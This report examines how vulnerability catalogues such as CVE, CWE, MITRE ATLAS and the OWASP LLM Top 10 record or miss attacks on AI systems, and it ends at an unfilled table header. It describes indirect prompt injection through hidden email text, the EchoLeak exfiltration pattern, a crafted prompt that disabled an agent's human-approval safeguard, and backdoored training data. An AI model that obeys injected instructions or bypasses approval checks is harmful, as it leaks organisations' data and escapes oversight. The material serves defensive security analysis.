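# Why security taxonomies such as the OWASP LLM Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS can miss new classes of attack on AI systems

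## What security catalogues record, and what it means to miss an attack

Security catalogues are public lists of flaws in computer systems, the mistakes behind those flaws and the methods attackers use. They give engineers at different companies a shared name and number for each entry. Some are much older than today's AI products. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains several of them, including the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), CWE celebrated twenty years in September 2026, and the version released the following month contains 956 weaknesses. MITRE created ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, after CWE because traditional security models leave out some of the routes that AI opens to an attacker, as Cunningham and Dotter explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026).

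Five kinds of catalogue bear on attacks against AI systems, and each counts in a different unit:

| Catalogue | Unit | Question for the user |
|---|---|---|
| CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | Vulnerability: a particular flaw in a particular product | Which product is flawed? |
| CWE | Weakness: a recurring type of mistake in design, code or configuration that can lead to vulnerabilities | What kind of mistake caused the flaw? |
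| MITRE ATT&CK and ATLAS | Attack technique: a way in which an adversary reaches a goal | What does an adversary do? |
| OWASP Top 10 lists | Risk category: a heading that groups causes, attacks and harms for the purpose of setting priorities | What deserves attention first? |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Named attack in the research literature | What do researchers call this? |

ATT&CK covers attacks on conventional computer networks, and ATLAS applies the same approach to AI. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes several Top 10 lists, including one for applications built on large language models. According to Security Boulevard, OWASP published a separate list for AI agents in December 2025. NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy and glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

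### One hostile email in five catalogues

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the company's files and sends messages. An outsider emails an employee and includes instructions, perhaps in white text on a white background, for the assistant to find the documents on a pending merger and send them to the outsider's address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden instructions along with everything else and sends the outsider the documents.

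The assistant is an AI agent, a model that calls tools and takes actions over several steps. The attack is a prompt injection, an input that makes a language model follow instructions its developer did not intend. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a sequence. The application builds that sequence by joining the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the employee's request and the contents of the mailbox. Markers show where each part begins, but the model has only learned from examples to give some parts more authority than others, so it can still follow a well-phrased instruction in an email. According to MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the CWE entry for this weakness, the model often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious.

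Aim Labs, a security research group, found an attack of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail, documents and chats. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak*, a case study named after the attack, that a single crafted email got past Microsoft's own filter for such messages and let an outsider without an account extract data. The data left by a different route from the one in the example above. In *11th June 2025*, Willison (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the model writes private data into a web address and the attacker's server receives the data as part of the request for that address. He traces all such attacks to a combination of three conditions: access to private data, exposure to hostile text and some way to send information out.

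Microsoft's CVE record for EchoLeak, reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), has the number CVE-2025-32711 and a severity of 9.3 out of 10. It describes the attack in one sentence, which says that "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot" allows an attacker to disclose information over a network. This tells an administrator which product had a flaw and how severe Microsoft considered it. The reader has to follow a link to the finders' own report to learn about the email, the hidden instruction and how the data got out. The severity also depends on who scores it. The US National Vulnerability Database gave the same flaw 7.5 because its analysts, unlike Microsoft's, did not count the attack as reaching beyond the vulnerable component or as altering any data.

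CWE has to record the same event as a type of mistake. The nearest entry is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", which MITRE files under the more general weakness of command injection. In CWE, neutralization means making untrusted input harmless before another component interprets it. The entry covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to separate user input from the developer's directives. This seems to fit the email assistant, but MITRE warns people who label flaws that prompts from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection", might have a different root cause, which it does not name.

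MITRE's *CWE VIEW*, a selection of weaknesses common in AI products, includes at least two that could explain EchoLeak. The developer may have failed to check the model's output before acting on it (CWE-1426), or may have let the assistant run with more privileges than its task required (CWE-250, for which MITRE gives "Excessive Agency" as an alternative term). The people who found EchoLeak leaned towards the privilege explanation. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, they insist that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data, especially when a language model does the reading. The two explanations lead to different fixes, and the incident alone does not show which is right.

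An analyst using ATLAS would instead break the event into steps. The hidden paragraph is an indirect injection, which MITRE's *Indirect* defines as an adversary planting prompts in a separate data channel that the model takes in. The search for the merger documents matches *AI Agent Tools*, in which an adversary prompts the AI service to call tools that retrieve data from an organisation's services. The outgoing message matches *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, which covers sensitive information sent out through a tool "as part of a seemingly legitimate action" and includes email as a variant. The tool itself may be sound. This breakdown helps a security team look for signs of each step separately, but a developer still has to work out what to build differently.

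The event involves the first three entries on OWASP's list for language model applications. In the August 2026 edition, these are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, in that order, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The first is an attack, the second is a harm, and the third is a decision to give the assistant too much freedom. This mix does little harm in a list of priorities, since a team that works on any of the three makes the theft less likely or less harmful. It would be a defect in a classification scheme, where each event ought to have one place.

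NIST's vocabulary includes the term "indirect prompt injection". Kai Greshake and colleagues used the same term in the subtitle of their 2023 paper, *Not what you've signed up for*, which MITRE cites in CWE-1427. A reader can use the term to find the experiments and the proposed defences, but not to find out which products have the flaw.

### Four ways to miss an attack

The simplest way for a catalogue to miss an attack is to have no entry for it. CWE had none for prompt injection until version 4.16, in November 2024. Until then, anyone who wanted to record the cause of such a flaw had to use a weakness that MITRE had written with other software in mind. OWASP already had a page on prompt injection by October 2023, so the attack was prominent there while it was still missing from CWE. Whether an attack is missing therefore depends on the catalogue and the date.

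An entry can also be too broad to guide a defence. For example, prompt injection covers both an employee who types a trick question to get round the assistant's rules and an outsider who plants instructions in an email the assistant reads. Filtering what employees type, or limiting what each account can reach, may stop the trick question. These measures help little against the planted email, because the employee is now the victim, making an innocent request about files they are allowed to see. Defending against that attack requires restricting what the assistant may do after it reads a stranger's text.

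The same difficulty appears in the first worked example that MITRE gives for CWE-1427. A small program prompts a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers, and an attacker appends an instruction to write a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate. MITRE's fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits, which works because legitimate input to this program always has that form. The same entry can also cover a flaw in an email assistant, but this fix would be useless there because legitimate input can be anything a person might write in an email.

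A catalogue entry can describe an attack accurately without identifying its cause. Filing the hostile email under ATLAS's indirect injection correctly records what the adversary did, but it doesn't settle whether the cause was a badly built prompt, unchecked output or excessive privilege. MITRE acknowledged in April 2026 that common AI attacks were still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses underneath them, and that much of the latest research had concentrated on the attacks. But it also observed that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities come down to ordinary weaknesses that occur in most kinds of software. In those cases, the catalogue already contains the cause, and only the way the attacker reached it is new.

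Finally, people may label a flaw with a different entry even when a good one exists. In August 2025, EchoLeak carried the label CWE-77, command injection, according to *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The later version of the record in GCVE has CWE-74, which covers all kinds of injection. Neither version uses CWE-1427, which had been available since November 2024. GitLab, a software development platform, had a flaw that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue by prompt injection. Its record, published in February 2025, has the CWE-1427 label, according to GCVE's *CWE-1427*. Someone searching for CWE-1427 would therefore find GitLab's leak but not Microsoft's EchoLeak, although in both cases private data left through an injected prompt.

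Microsoft's label was not clearly a mistake, because the hostile text came from a third party, and MITRE's note advises labellers to consider another weakness in that situation. But CWE-74 is hardly a more exact diagnosis, and the move from CWE-77 made the label vaguer. In a podcast episode that MITRE announced in May 2026, members of the CWE team discussed choosing overly broad entries as a common problem in labelling generally. A new edition does not fix this by itself. MITRE's list of differences between CWE 4.20 and CWE 5.0, the October 2026 release, does not include CWE-1427 among the entries whose name, description or relationships changed.

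A short priority list needs separate treatment because it does not claim to be complete. OWASP (2026) presents its list for language model applications as a guide to the "most critical" risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that such lists are meant to help developers and security staff decide what to do first. A list of ten has to leave some risks out. MITRE, for example, publishes an annual Top 25 of dangerous weaknesses alongside the full CWE. In January 2026 it also released the fifteen that had ranked from 26th to 40th, commenting that they were still prevalent and severe enough to cause concern. All fifteen were already in CWE. The absence of an attack from an OWASP list is therefore not in itself an error, but it becomes one if the attack does more harm than something on the list, or if a reader assumes the ten headings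 cover every danger.

### Who relies on the catalogues

That last mistake is easy to make because security teams draw test plans from the lists. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripted scenarios that imitate attacks on AI systems. The first ones include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and MITRE plans to build the scenarios into Caldera, its tool for automated attack exercises. A team that tests by the catalogue will rehearse the techniques in it, and will test an unlisted attack only if somebody on the team happens to think of it.

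The makers of scanners and reporting tools build CWE numbers into their software, so MITRE warned them in advance that the format of CWE 5.0 could break their programs and kept an older format going in parallel. Such tools can also follow links from one catalogue to another, but there are few such links for prompt injection. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, has a page for CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The page, which MITRE marks as experimental, lists no related defences or attacks. A program that looked up countermeasures there would find none, even though the weakness has its own entry.

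Buyers use the catalogues to question their suppliers. In *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ties the list to its campaigns for building and procuring secure technology. MITRE names customers among the intended readers of its AI selection, so that they can ask development teams to meet minimum expectations. Auditors use the lists less directly, through standards that refer to CWE and through cross-references such as those from OWASP's ten risks to NIST, ATLAS and CWE. A supplier can truthfully answer every question on a checklist based on these catalogues and still sell an assistant that obeys instructions in strangers' emails, if the checklist omits that weakness or covers it only under a broad entry such as "injection".

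## Which AI flaws enter the public vulnerability record

Before a flaw enters CVE, someone has to find it and report it, usually to the company behind the product. A CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation entitled to assign CVE numbers, then decides whether the flaw counts as a vulnerability. If it does, the authority reserves a number, publishes a record once the company is ready to disclose, and names the CWE weakness that caused the flaw, a step called root-cause mapping. Other bodies, such as CISA and the US National Vulnerability Database, later add severity ratings and product identifiers. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that there are more than 530 numbering authorities. They include Microsoft, GitLab, Amazon and OpenAI, so companies often decide whether flaws in their own products get a number.

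Two records show how differently the process of recording an AI flaw can go. One, listed under MITRE's CWE-1427, is for the GitLab flaw that let an attacker extract a private issue. The other is GCVE's copy of the EchoLeak record.

| | GitLab, CVE-2024-3303 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2025-32711 |
|---|---|---|
| Number reserved | 4 April 2024 | 9 April 2025 |
| Record published | 13 February 2025 | 11 June 2025 |
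| Affected versions | Three ranges, the earliest from 16.0 | None given |
| Action for customers | Upgrade to 17.6.5, 17.7.4, 17.8.2 or later | None, since Microsoft runs the service |
| CWE label | CWE-1427 (prompt injection) | First CWE-77 (command injection), later CWE-74 (injection in general) |
| Vendor's severity score | 6.4 | 9.3 |

### Where a flaw can drop out

An outside researcher reported GitLab's flaw through the company's bug bounty programme, which pays for such reports. Other AI flaws never reach the people who assign CVE numbers, because the vendor treats them as safety problems. OpenAI's CVE assignment policy (2025) excludes hallucinations, "policy bypasses" and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what its developer has tried to forbid), and asks people to report these through separate channels. The policy also covers only flaws discovered outside OpenAI's standard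 internal security processes. By contrast, GitLab's record for another prompt injection flaw, published in October 2026, credits one of its own employees.

Reports of AI flaws can also be overlooked when too many reports arrive. CVE Program (2026) held an online forum in July on the flaws that AI tools now discover. Some participants described backlogs, less attention for each report, and tenfold increases in reports, many of them duplicates or well written but wrong. Most of these reports concern flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, but the same staff often have to read reports about flaws in AI products. The organisers called their polling a beta test, so the answers are better evidence of what the problems are than of how large they are.

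Vendors differ most in which flaws their numbering authorities give a CVE number. OpenAI generally assigns numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to "server-side issues". Under this policy, a flaw like EchoLeak in ChatGPT would normally get no number if the fault lay on OpenAI's servers. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a number, although Copilot is also a hosted service. OpenAI's rule has some justification, since administrators mainly need CVE to find out what to update, and they have nothing to update in a hosted service. But CVE is also the closest thing the field has to a history of what went wrong, and the rule leaves much of a large AI company's business out of it.

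The public learns nothing from a reserved number until the record is published. GitLab took ten months to publish its record. Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025), and its record appeared about five months later. A published record can also contain very little detail. GitLab's description is a single sentence, and both of the pages it links to for details require special permission, so a researcher cannot learn from the record where the attacker put the injected text.

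Root-cause mapping comes next, and GitLab's delay helped with it. CWE-1427 did not exist when GitLab reserved the CVE number, but it was three months old when the record came out. Microsoft, by contrast, had made EchoLeak's label vaguer by February 2026.

The prompt injection category also includes at least one flaw that probably has nothing to do with AI. In November 2026 Johnson Controls, which makes building equipment, published a record for an installer that an attacker can trick into loading the wrong file. The record is listed under MITRE's CWE-1427 and describes the weakness as "improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting". The most likely explanation is a one-digit typo, because CWE-427 covers programs that search for their files in unsafe places.

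Enrichment could catch such errors, but it mostly adds other kinds of information. CISA reviewed the Johnson Controls record four days after publication and added its own assessment of how an attacker might use the flaw, but left the label unchanged. For EchoLeak, the National Vulnerability Database calculated its own severity score but kept Microsoft's CWE label and added none of its own. In August 2025, the CVE Program, not Microsoft, added the record's only link to an explanation of the attack from Aim Labs, which found the flaw.

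### The CVE Program's rules for AI

Numbering authorities had little guidance when they first received reports about AI. In January 2025 the CVE Program's AI working group was surveying how authorities assigned numbers and trying to set "guardrails" for them, according to CVE Program (2025). On 18 February the group published its guidance as a blog post, "CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities", and the CVE Program then asked the authorities and other AI groups for comments.

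The central issue is what counts as a vulnerability. According to NVIDIA's summary of CVE policy, it must be a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. By that definition, an email assistant that sends merger documents to a stranger clearly has a vulnerability, but a chatbot that writes a rude poem does not, even if its developer tried hard to prevent it.

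The working group also drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record that the draft covers prompt injection and "model deserialization bugs", in which loading a model file runs code that an attacker has hidden inside it. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. Flaws in applications are easier for the numbering authority to handle because an application has an owner and a version number.

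The February 2025 guidance still appears to be the Program's main statement on the subject. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* cited it in April 2026 as the reference on assigning numbers to AI flaws. A newer document, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, sets rules for AI companies that want to assign numbers to flaws they discover. These companies may not assign numbers to flaws in a product whose supplier is itself a numbering authority. For other suppliers' products, they may assign a number and publish after 72 hours if no other authority has acted. The pilot could bring many more flaws into CVE, but it does not settle how to handle a jailbreak or a poisoned model.

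The pilot does require a complete CWE mapping for every record, which may be hard to get right. At the July forum, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research on how well language models identify weaknesses in code. The models were better at detecting vulnerable code than at naming the exact CWE entry, and sometimes chose the right family but the wrong entry within it. Okeke acknowledged that the labels he tested against, which came from existing CVE records, might contain errors. If AI companies let their models fill in this field, human reviewers will have to check the CWE entry as well as whether the bug is real.

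### Flaws that have no version number

CVE works best when a flaw is in an identifiable product and the maker can fix it. GitLab's flaw meets both conditions, so customers can compare their version with the three ranges in the record and upgrade. Many AI flaws fail one of these conditions.

A jailbreak may work on a model regardless of the application that uses it. It often harms no one's data, and a developer may be able to make it less likely to succeed but not prevent it. NVIDIA argues that individual models usually shouldn't be assigned CVE numbers, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around them. It takes the same position on attacks that recover training data, in which an attacker can sometimes work out whether a person's record was in the training set or get a model to reproduce passages it has memorised. NVIDIA considers the model to be "behaving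 as expected" in these cases and recommends addressing the problem in the wider system, for example by monitoring queries.

The argument is sound about repairs. A hospital that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model can monitor queries but probably can't retrain the model. But the hospital first has to know that this model outputs memorised text more readily than others, and it can't learn that from a record that names only applications.

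A similar gap arises when many products share the same property. Willison wrote that EchoLeak extended a pattern already familiar from a dozen products. CVE can give each of those products a number, but not the pattern itself. Only the CWE label can link them, and that fails if each vendor chooses a different one. The format is also poorly suited to attacks that combine several flaws. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued at the July forum that CVE information should do more to show how vulnerabilities chain together, since a weakness that looks minor alone can matter a great deal in combination.

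Another problem is that hosted models can change after a flaw is fixed, while conventional vulnerability records depend on a fixed version staying fixed. MITRE's advice for CWE-1427 is to run the same test several times, because a model's answers vary, and to test again whenever the developer changes the model or updates its weights. A company can make such a change without altering its application's version number. The model can also be hard to find in a record. For example, the record for Windsurf, a coding tool that followed instructions hidden in a file name, lists the product's version, 1.10.7, in its structured fields. It names the model in use, SWE-1, only in the free-text description, where a scanner that matches version numbers would not look for it.

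Poisoned training data fits the CVE system worst. An attacker plants examples that teach the model a harmful behavior, perhaps one that appears only in response to a certain phrase. NVIDIA lists this among the failures that look like vulnerabilities but do not meet CVE's definition. The flaw may lie in a dataset that several companies used, while the harm appears much later in products whose own code is sound. An authority could still assign a CVE number to one poisoned model distributed as a file, but writing a useful record for every model trained on the same data would be much harder.

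### Counting the records

Few records have the prompt injection label, but the number is rising quickly. A copy of MITRE's entry on GCVE's site listed 19 records on 15 October 2026, and the copy at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 on 17 November. At least ten labelled records appeared between those dates, which accounts for the whole difference. Across the databases, at least six labelled records date from 2025 and at least seventeen from 2026.

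These totals depend on the database. The aggregator vuln.today showed only 17 records under MITRE's number later in November. Both November lists include the Johnson Controls installer. A few organisations also do much of the labelling. VulnCheck, a security company, assigned the label to at least six of the seventeen from 2026. If it used another label, prompt injection would appear much less common without any change in the products.

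Even the highest total is tiny compared with the full CVE list. Jerry Gamblin, then at Cisco, calculated an average of 174 new CVE records a day in the early months of 2026, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). At that rate, the Program adds 29 records, as many as in that total, in about four hours.

Nobody seems to have published a matching count of flaws in AI products that carry older labels, such as CWE-78 (operating system command injection) or CWE-94 (code injection). Such a count would be hard to produce because a CVE record has no field that marks a product as AI, and the labels overlap. For example, Vibe-Trading, an AI agent for financial trading, passed commands written by its model to the operating system with no list of permitted commands and no approval step. VulnCheck labeled the flaw CWE-1427 because the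 attacker's instructions arrived through a document or web page. Another authority could reasonably have chosen CWE-78 because the agent ran commands without these safeguards.

Counting AI flaws therefore requires reading each record's description. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents to do this for records from 2021 to 2025. The system sorts the records into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks on AI, and one part of it criticises the choices of another. It does not rely on CWE labels, but it still depends on the vendors' descriptions, which are sometimes only one sentence long. It also cannot find flaws that never received a record.

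### Ordinary software or a separate register

Some specialists think the worry about missing AI flaws is overdone. Jonathan Spring of CISA gave a talk titled "AI Systems Are Software Systems", and in a 2023 article, he and Christine Lai argued that software must be secure by design and that AI is no exception. On this view, the existing processes for reporting and repairing software flaws should cover AI too. MITRE cites both works and adds its own argument about prompt injection, which AI researchers often treat as a new kind of problem because a language model does not firmly separate instructions from the data it is meant to work on. MITRE argues that this distinction matters less for CWE, which describes insecure behaviour whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data.

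Several of the records support this view. Lavish, an editor that works with AI agents, ran a small server on the user's computer that did not check who was sending it requests. A hostile website could use the server to read the user's files, which required no language model, and to queue instructions for the agent. The record has four CWE labels, three of which describe familiar mistakes, such as missing authentication. Amazon's toolkit for building agents had a safeguard that asked a human before running code, but a crafted prompt could disable this safeguard by passing a particular setting. A competent reviewer with no knowledge of AI could have spotted the underlying mistake in either product.

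But CVE records are weak evidence that most AI flaws are ordinary. The process favours flaws with a clear owner, a version number and a fix, which are the ones that look most like ordinary software bugs. OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks alone means that its CVE records will contain fewer unusual flaws. Spring and MITRE may well be right about the flaws people report to vendors as security bugs, but the records cannot show what share of all AI flaws those are.

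In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It would include standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to every company it might affect. The shared infrastructure would address CVE's weakness most directly, because a report of a jailbreak that works on five companies' models would reach all five.

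Progress since then has been piecemeal. OpenAI accepts safety reports outside the CVE process, but its CVE policy does not promise to publish them. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* instead recommends building new AI vulnerability standards into trusted frameworks such as the CVE Program. As a security vendor, the company has an interest in standards its products can use, but there is a good practical argument for this approach, because thousands of organisations already read CVE records and a new register would have to persuade them to use it. The CVE Program has not committed to a wider role. Its July 2026 forum produced no clear consensus on broader changes, and participants were mostly concerned with handling the reports they already had.

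Catalogues that rely on CVE records depend on decisions about which flaws get a record and how they are labelled. MITRE's annual Top 25, for instance, ranks weaknesses by how often they appear in CVE records and how severe the flaws are. Suppose two email assistants leak documents through the same hidden instruction. One vendor sells installed software and publishes a record with CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection. The other runs a hosted service and fixes the flaw without requesting a CVE number. The ranking counts only one case of prompt injection. It would still count only one if the second vendor published a record but labelled the flaw as injection in general, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

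## How OWASP chooses and ranks its ten risks

OWASP ranks the risks to language model applications mainly by vote. An attack can therefore get onto the list without a CVE record, but somebody has to propose it and enough voters have to take it seriously. When the project drew up its first edition, published in 2023, voters had little to rely on but their own judgment. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at that time.

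For the 2025 edition, a larger group of contributors brainstormed, voted, and took feedback from professionals who defend LLM applications, according to Wilson's statement in OWASP's announcement. A specialist who had seen a new kind of attack had to describe it before the vote. Voters who had never encountered it then had to weigh it against risks they dealt with every week.

Some contributors work for companies that sell security products. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam, and Palo Alto Networks says it contributed to the 2026 edition, according to an announcement by the list's publisher, OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026). These contributors see many attacks, but they may most readily notice the risks their own products address.

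The 2026 edition appeared at the start of August but was easy to overlook. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on the Taiwanese site iThome, Eric (2026) describes checking OWASP's website on 5 and 12 August. On both days, the list's main page still showed the 2025 edition, with a statement that no newer one existed, while the new document was on a separate resources page. A security team that started from the main page that week would have planned its tests using the old list.

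### Votes and incidents in the 2026 edition

In 2026, OWASP checked the vote against actual incidents for the first time. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category, and 6,639 of the incidents had enough detail to be sorted this way. The vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project leads said they chose this split so that "one noisy year of data" would not overturn the judgment of the people doing the work (Help Net Security, *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, 2026).

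The weights alone do not determine the order, because OWASP could have combined either scores or ranks. ReversingLabs, Help Net Security and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) all give the weights but not the formula. Using scores instead of ranks can change which risk comes first, as in the following example, where all figures are invented and scores are out of 100.

| Risk | Vote score | Incident score | Weighted score (higher is worse) | Weighted average of ranks (lower is worse) |
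|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 4 | 76 | 2.25 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 76 | 72 | 75 | 2.00 |
| Excessive agency | 72 | 68 | 71 | 3.00 |
| Supply chain | 64 | 40 | 58 | 4.00 |
| Misinformation | 24 | 100 | 43 | 4.75 |
| Improper output handling | 40 | 28 | 37 | 5.00 |

Prompt injection's weighted score is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 4 = 76, which puts it first. It ranks first of six in the vote and last on incidents, so its average rank is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 6 = 2.25, which puts it second. Misinformation comes last in the vote but ranks above improper output handling under both methods because it does so much better on incidents.

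The actual results suggest that OWASP combined scores rather than ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on raw incidents alone. Its incident rank was therefore eleventh at best, which makes its weighted average rank 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 at best. OWASP found that the vote and the incidents agreed about sensitive information disclosure. If that risk came second in both, its average rank would be 2, and averaging ranks would have put it first, but it finished second.

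Alternatively, the project leads may have used their own judgment to correct prompt injection's position. Invicti says the risk held first place mainly because OWASP believes good defences keep its incident count low. ReversingLabs, however, reports that the balance between the vote and the incidents determines every final rank. OWASP could settle the matter by publishing each candidate's scores.

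If OWASP did combine scores, the incidents' influence would also depend on how the scores were scaled. Suppose the incident score is a risk's share of all sorted incidents. A risk behind a fifth of them would score 20 and, with a weight of one quarter, add 5 points to the total. Vote scores ranging from 20 to 100, with a weight of three quarters, would add 15 to 75 points. The incidents would then have much less than a quarter of the influence on the order.

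### An attack with no label

Prompt injection ranked eleventh by incidents, so the classifiers must have used at least eleven categories, and at least one did not make the final list of ten. The press and vendor accounts do not name any category that was left out. Knowing the runners-up would be useful, as it is when MITRE publishes the weaknesses that narrowly missed its Top 25.

An attack class left off the ballot fares worse than a runner-up. Suppose that criminals learn to pose as a trusted AI agent and place orders with other companies' purchasing agents, but neither the ballot nor the classifiers have a category for this attack. Its vote score would be zero because nobody could vote for it, and its incident score would be zero because no incident could receive its label, whether it happened 600 times last year or 6,000.

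Those 600 incidents would still need a category, and a classifier might assign them to the nearest one, perhaps excessive agency, because the purchasing agents could spend money. In the invented table, this could raise excessive agency's incident score from 68 to 92 and its weighted score from 71 to 77, enough to put it at the top of the list. Readers would conclude that agents have too much freedom, which may be true, but they would not learn that somebody was impersonating the agents.

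A classifier could avoid this mistake if it had a "none of these" label and people read the incidents given that label. The accounts of OWASP's method do not mention such a label. They also do not report how often the classifiers put incidents in the wrong category.

The 1,075 incidents that the classifiers did not sort, 14% of the total, raise the same problem. The 6,639 sorted incidents would average about 664 per category if spread over ten categories, so the unsorted group is larger than an average category would be. Wilson's description of the sorted incidents as ones that "carried enough detail to sort" suggests that the remaining records were too brief. This is plausible because some CVE descriptions are a single sentence long. But a classifier may also fail on a detailed record that describes something unfamiliar, as records of a new attack class would.

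OWASP could check this with little effort by having people read 100 unsorted records chosen at random. If they found no new type of attack, they could be about 95% confident that such attacks made up less than 3% of the group, or roughly 32 incidents. Finding even five attacks of the same unfamiliar kind would be a good reason to add a candidate to the next ballot.

### Why prompt injection has so few incidents

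The vote and the incident data differ most on prompt injection and misinformation. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident data alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident data. Giving the incident data a quarter of the weight was enough to move misinformation from ninth place in 2025 to seventh.

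OWASP attributes prompt injection's low incident count to a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard to stop these attacks that few successful ones reach a public database, and the count therefore understates the risk. This is a reasonable concern for any ranking by incidents, because a low count can reflect effective defenses rather than a low risk.

But the explanation fits poorly with what OWASP and its leaders say about the defences. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* says that OWASP opens the guidance in its prompt injection entry by admitting there is no reliable way to prevent the attack. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If both statements are right, defences that stop the injection itself can hardly explain why the attack fell out of the top ten.

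Defences that limit the damage are a more likely explanation. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, points out in the same article that an agent with access to only one record cannot expose a whole database, even after an attacker has manipulated it. An injection that succeeds but achieves nothing may never appear in a public report, which could account for part of the gap. However, companies also spend a great deal on preventing leaks of confidential data, and OWASP found no similar gap for sensitive information disclosure.

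Another possible explanation is that the databases contain many more prompt injections, recorded as something else. One incident can fit several of OWASP's categories. For example, EchoLeak's CVE description mentions both "Ai command injection" and the disclosure of information, so a classifier that had to choose one category could reasonably choose either. A wrong CWE label alone would not hide a prompt injection, because OWASP's classifiers read the records themselves.

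OWASP's own diagram of the ten risks shows how often this problem could arise. It arranges them in three rings according to their part in an attack, as DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes:

| Part in an attack | Risks |
|---|---|
| Entry point | Prompt injection; supply chain; data and model poisoning |
| Amplifier, which makes the attack do more damage | Hidden context exposure; vector and embedding weaknesses; improper output handling; excessive agency |
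| Impact | Sensitive information disclosure; unbounded consumption; misinformation |

An attack may pass through all three rings. Eric notes that the amplifiers have dashed outlines in the diagram to show that they can belong to more than one ring. For instance, excessive agency can also be an entry point when somebody has compromised a tool the agent calls.

People who report an incident usually know its impact, because that is how they noticed the problem. They may never find out how the attacker got in, especially if the instructions were in an email that nobody kept. A database built from such reports would contain many leaks and wrong answers, but few confirmed prompt injections. This matches OWASP's findings, in which misinformation ranked near the top and prompt injection ranked low.

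OWASP could test the two explanations by rereading a sample of the incidents filed under sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, and recording how each attack began. Few should have begun with an injected prompt if defences explain the low count, but many should have if labelling does. The published accounts report no such check. Until OWASP carries one out, labelling seems at least as good an explanation as defences, because it also explains why the categories for impacts did so well.

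A low count is a sign that current spending is working only if OWASP's explanation is right. Under the rival explanation, the count doesn't show whether the spending works, and a company could be suffering prompt injections that it records only as data leaks.

### What counts as a misinformation incident

OWASP uses "misinformation" to mean wrong or misleading output that looks credible enough to influence a decision or an automated process. It doesn't require an attacker. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant invents a security flaw and files an urgent report about it, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw.

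Invicti suggests that voters underestimated misinformation because they judged it by how people used language models in the past, when a wrong answer usually went no further than a chat window. In newer systems, a wrong answer may lead directly to an action. This argument is sound but incomplete, because the choice of sources probably also raised misinformation's rank. A database of AI harms will include cases in which a system made a mistake, but vulnerability databases mostly leave out such cases. The accounts do not break down the 7,714 incidents by source. If OWASP had used only vulnerability databases, misinformation might have ranked much lower even if it happened just as often.

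Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads a separate OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about and the incidents measure what has already caused harm. A new attack class could score badly on both, because it may have caused no recorded harm yet and may worry only the few researchers who have demonstrated it.

### How ten categories take in new attacks

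The list has ten places, so a new risk has to displace an old one or share its category. In 2025, OWASP made room for two new categories by dissolving two others. Respan (2026), which sells tools for testing AI agents, has traced all the entries through the three editions:

| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
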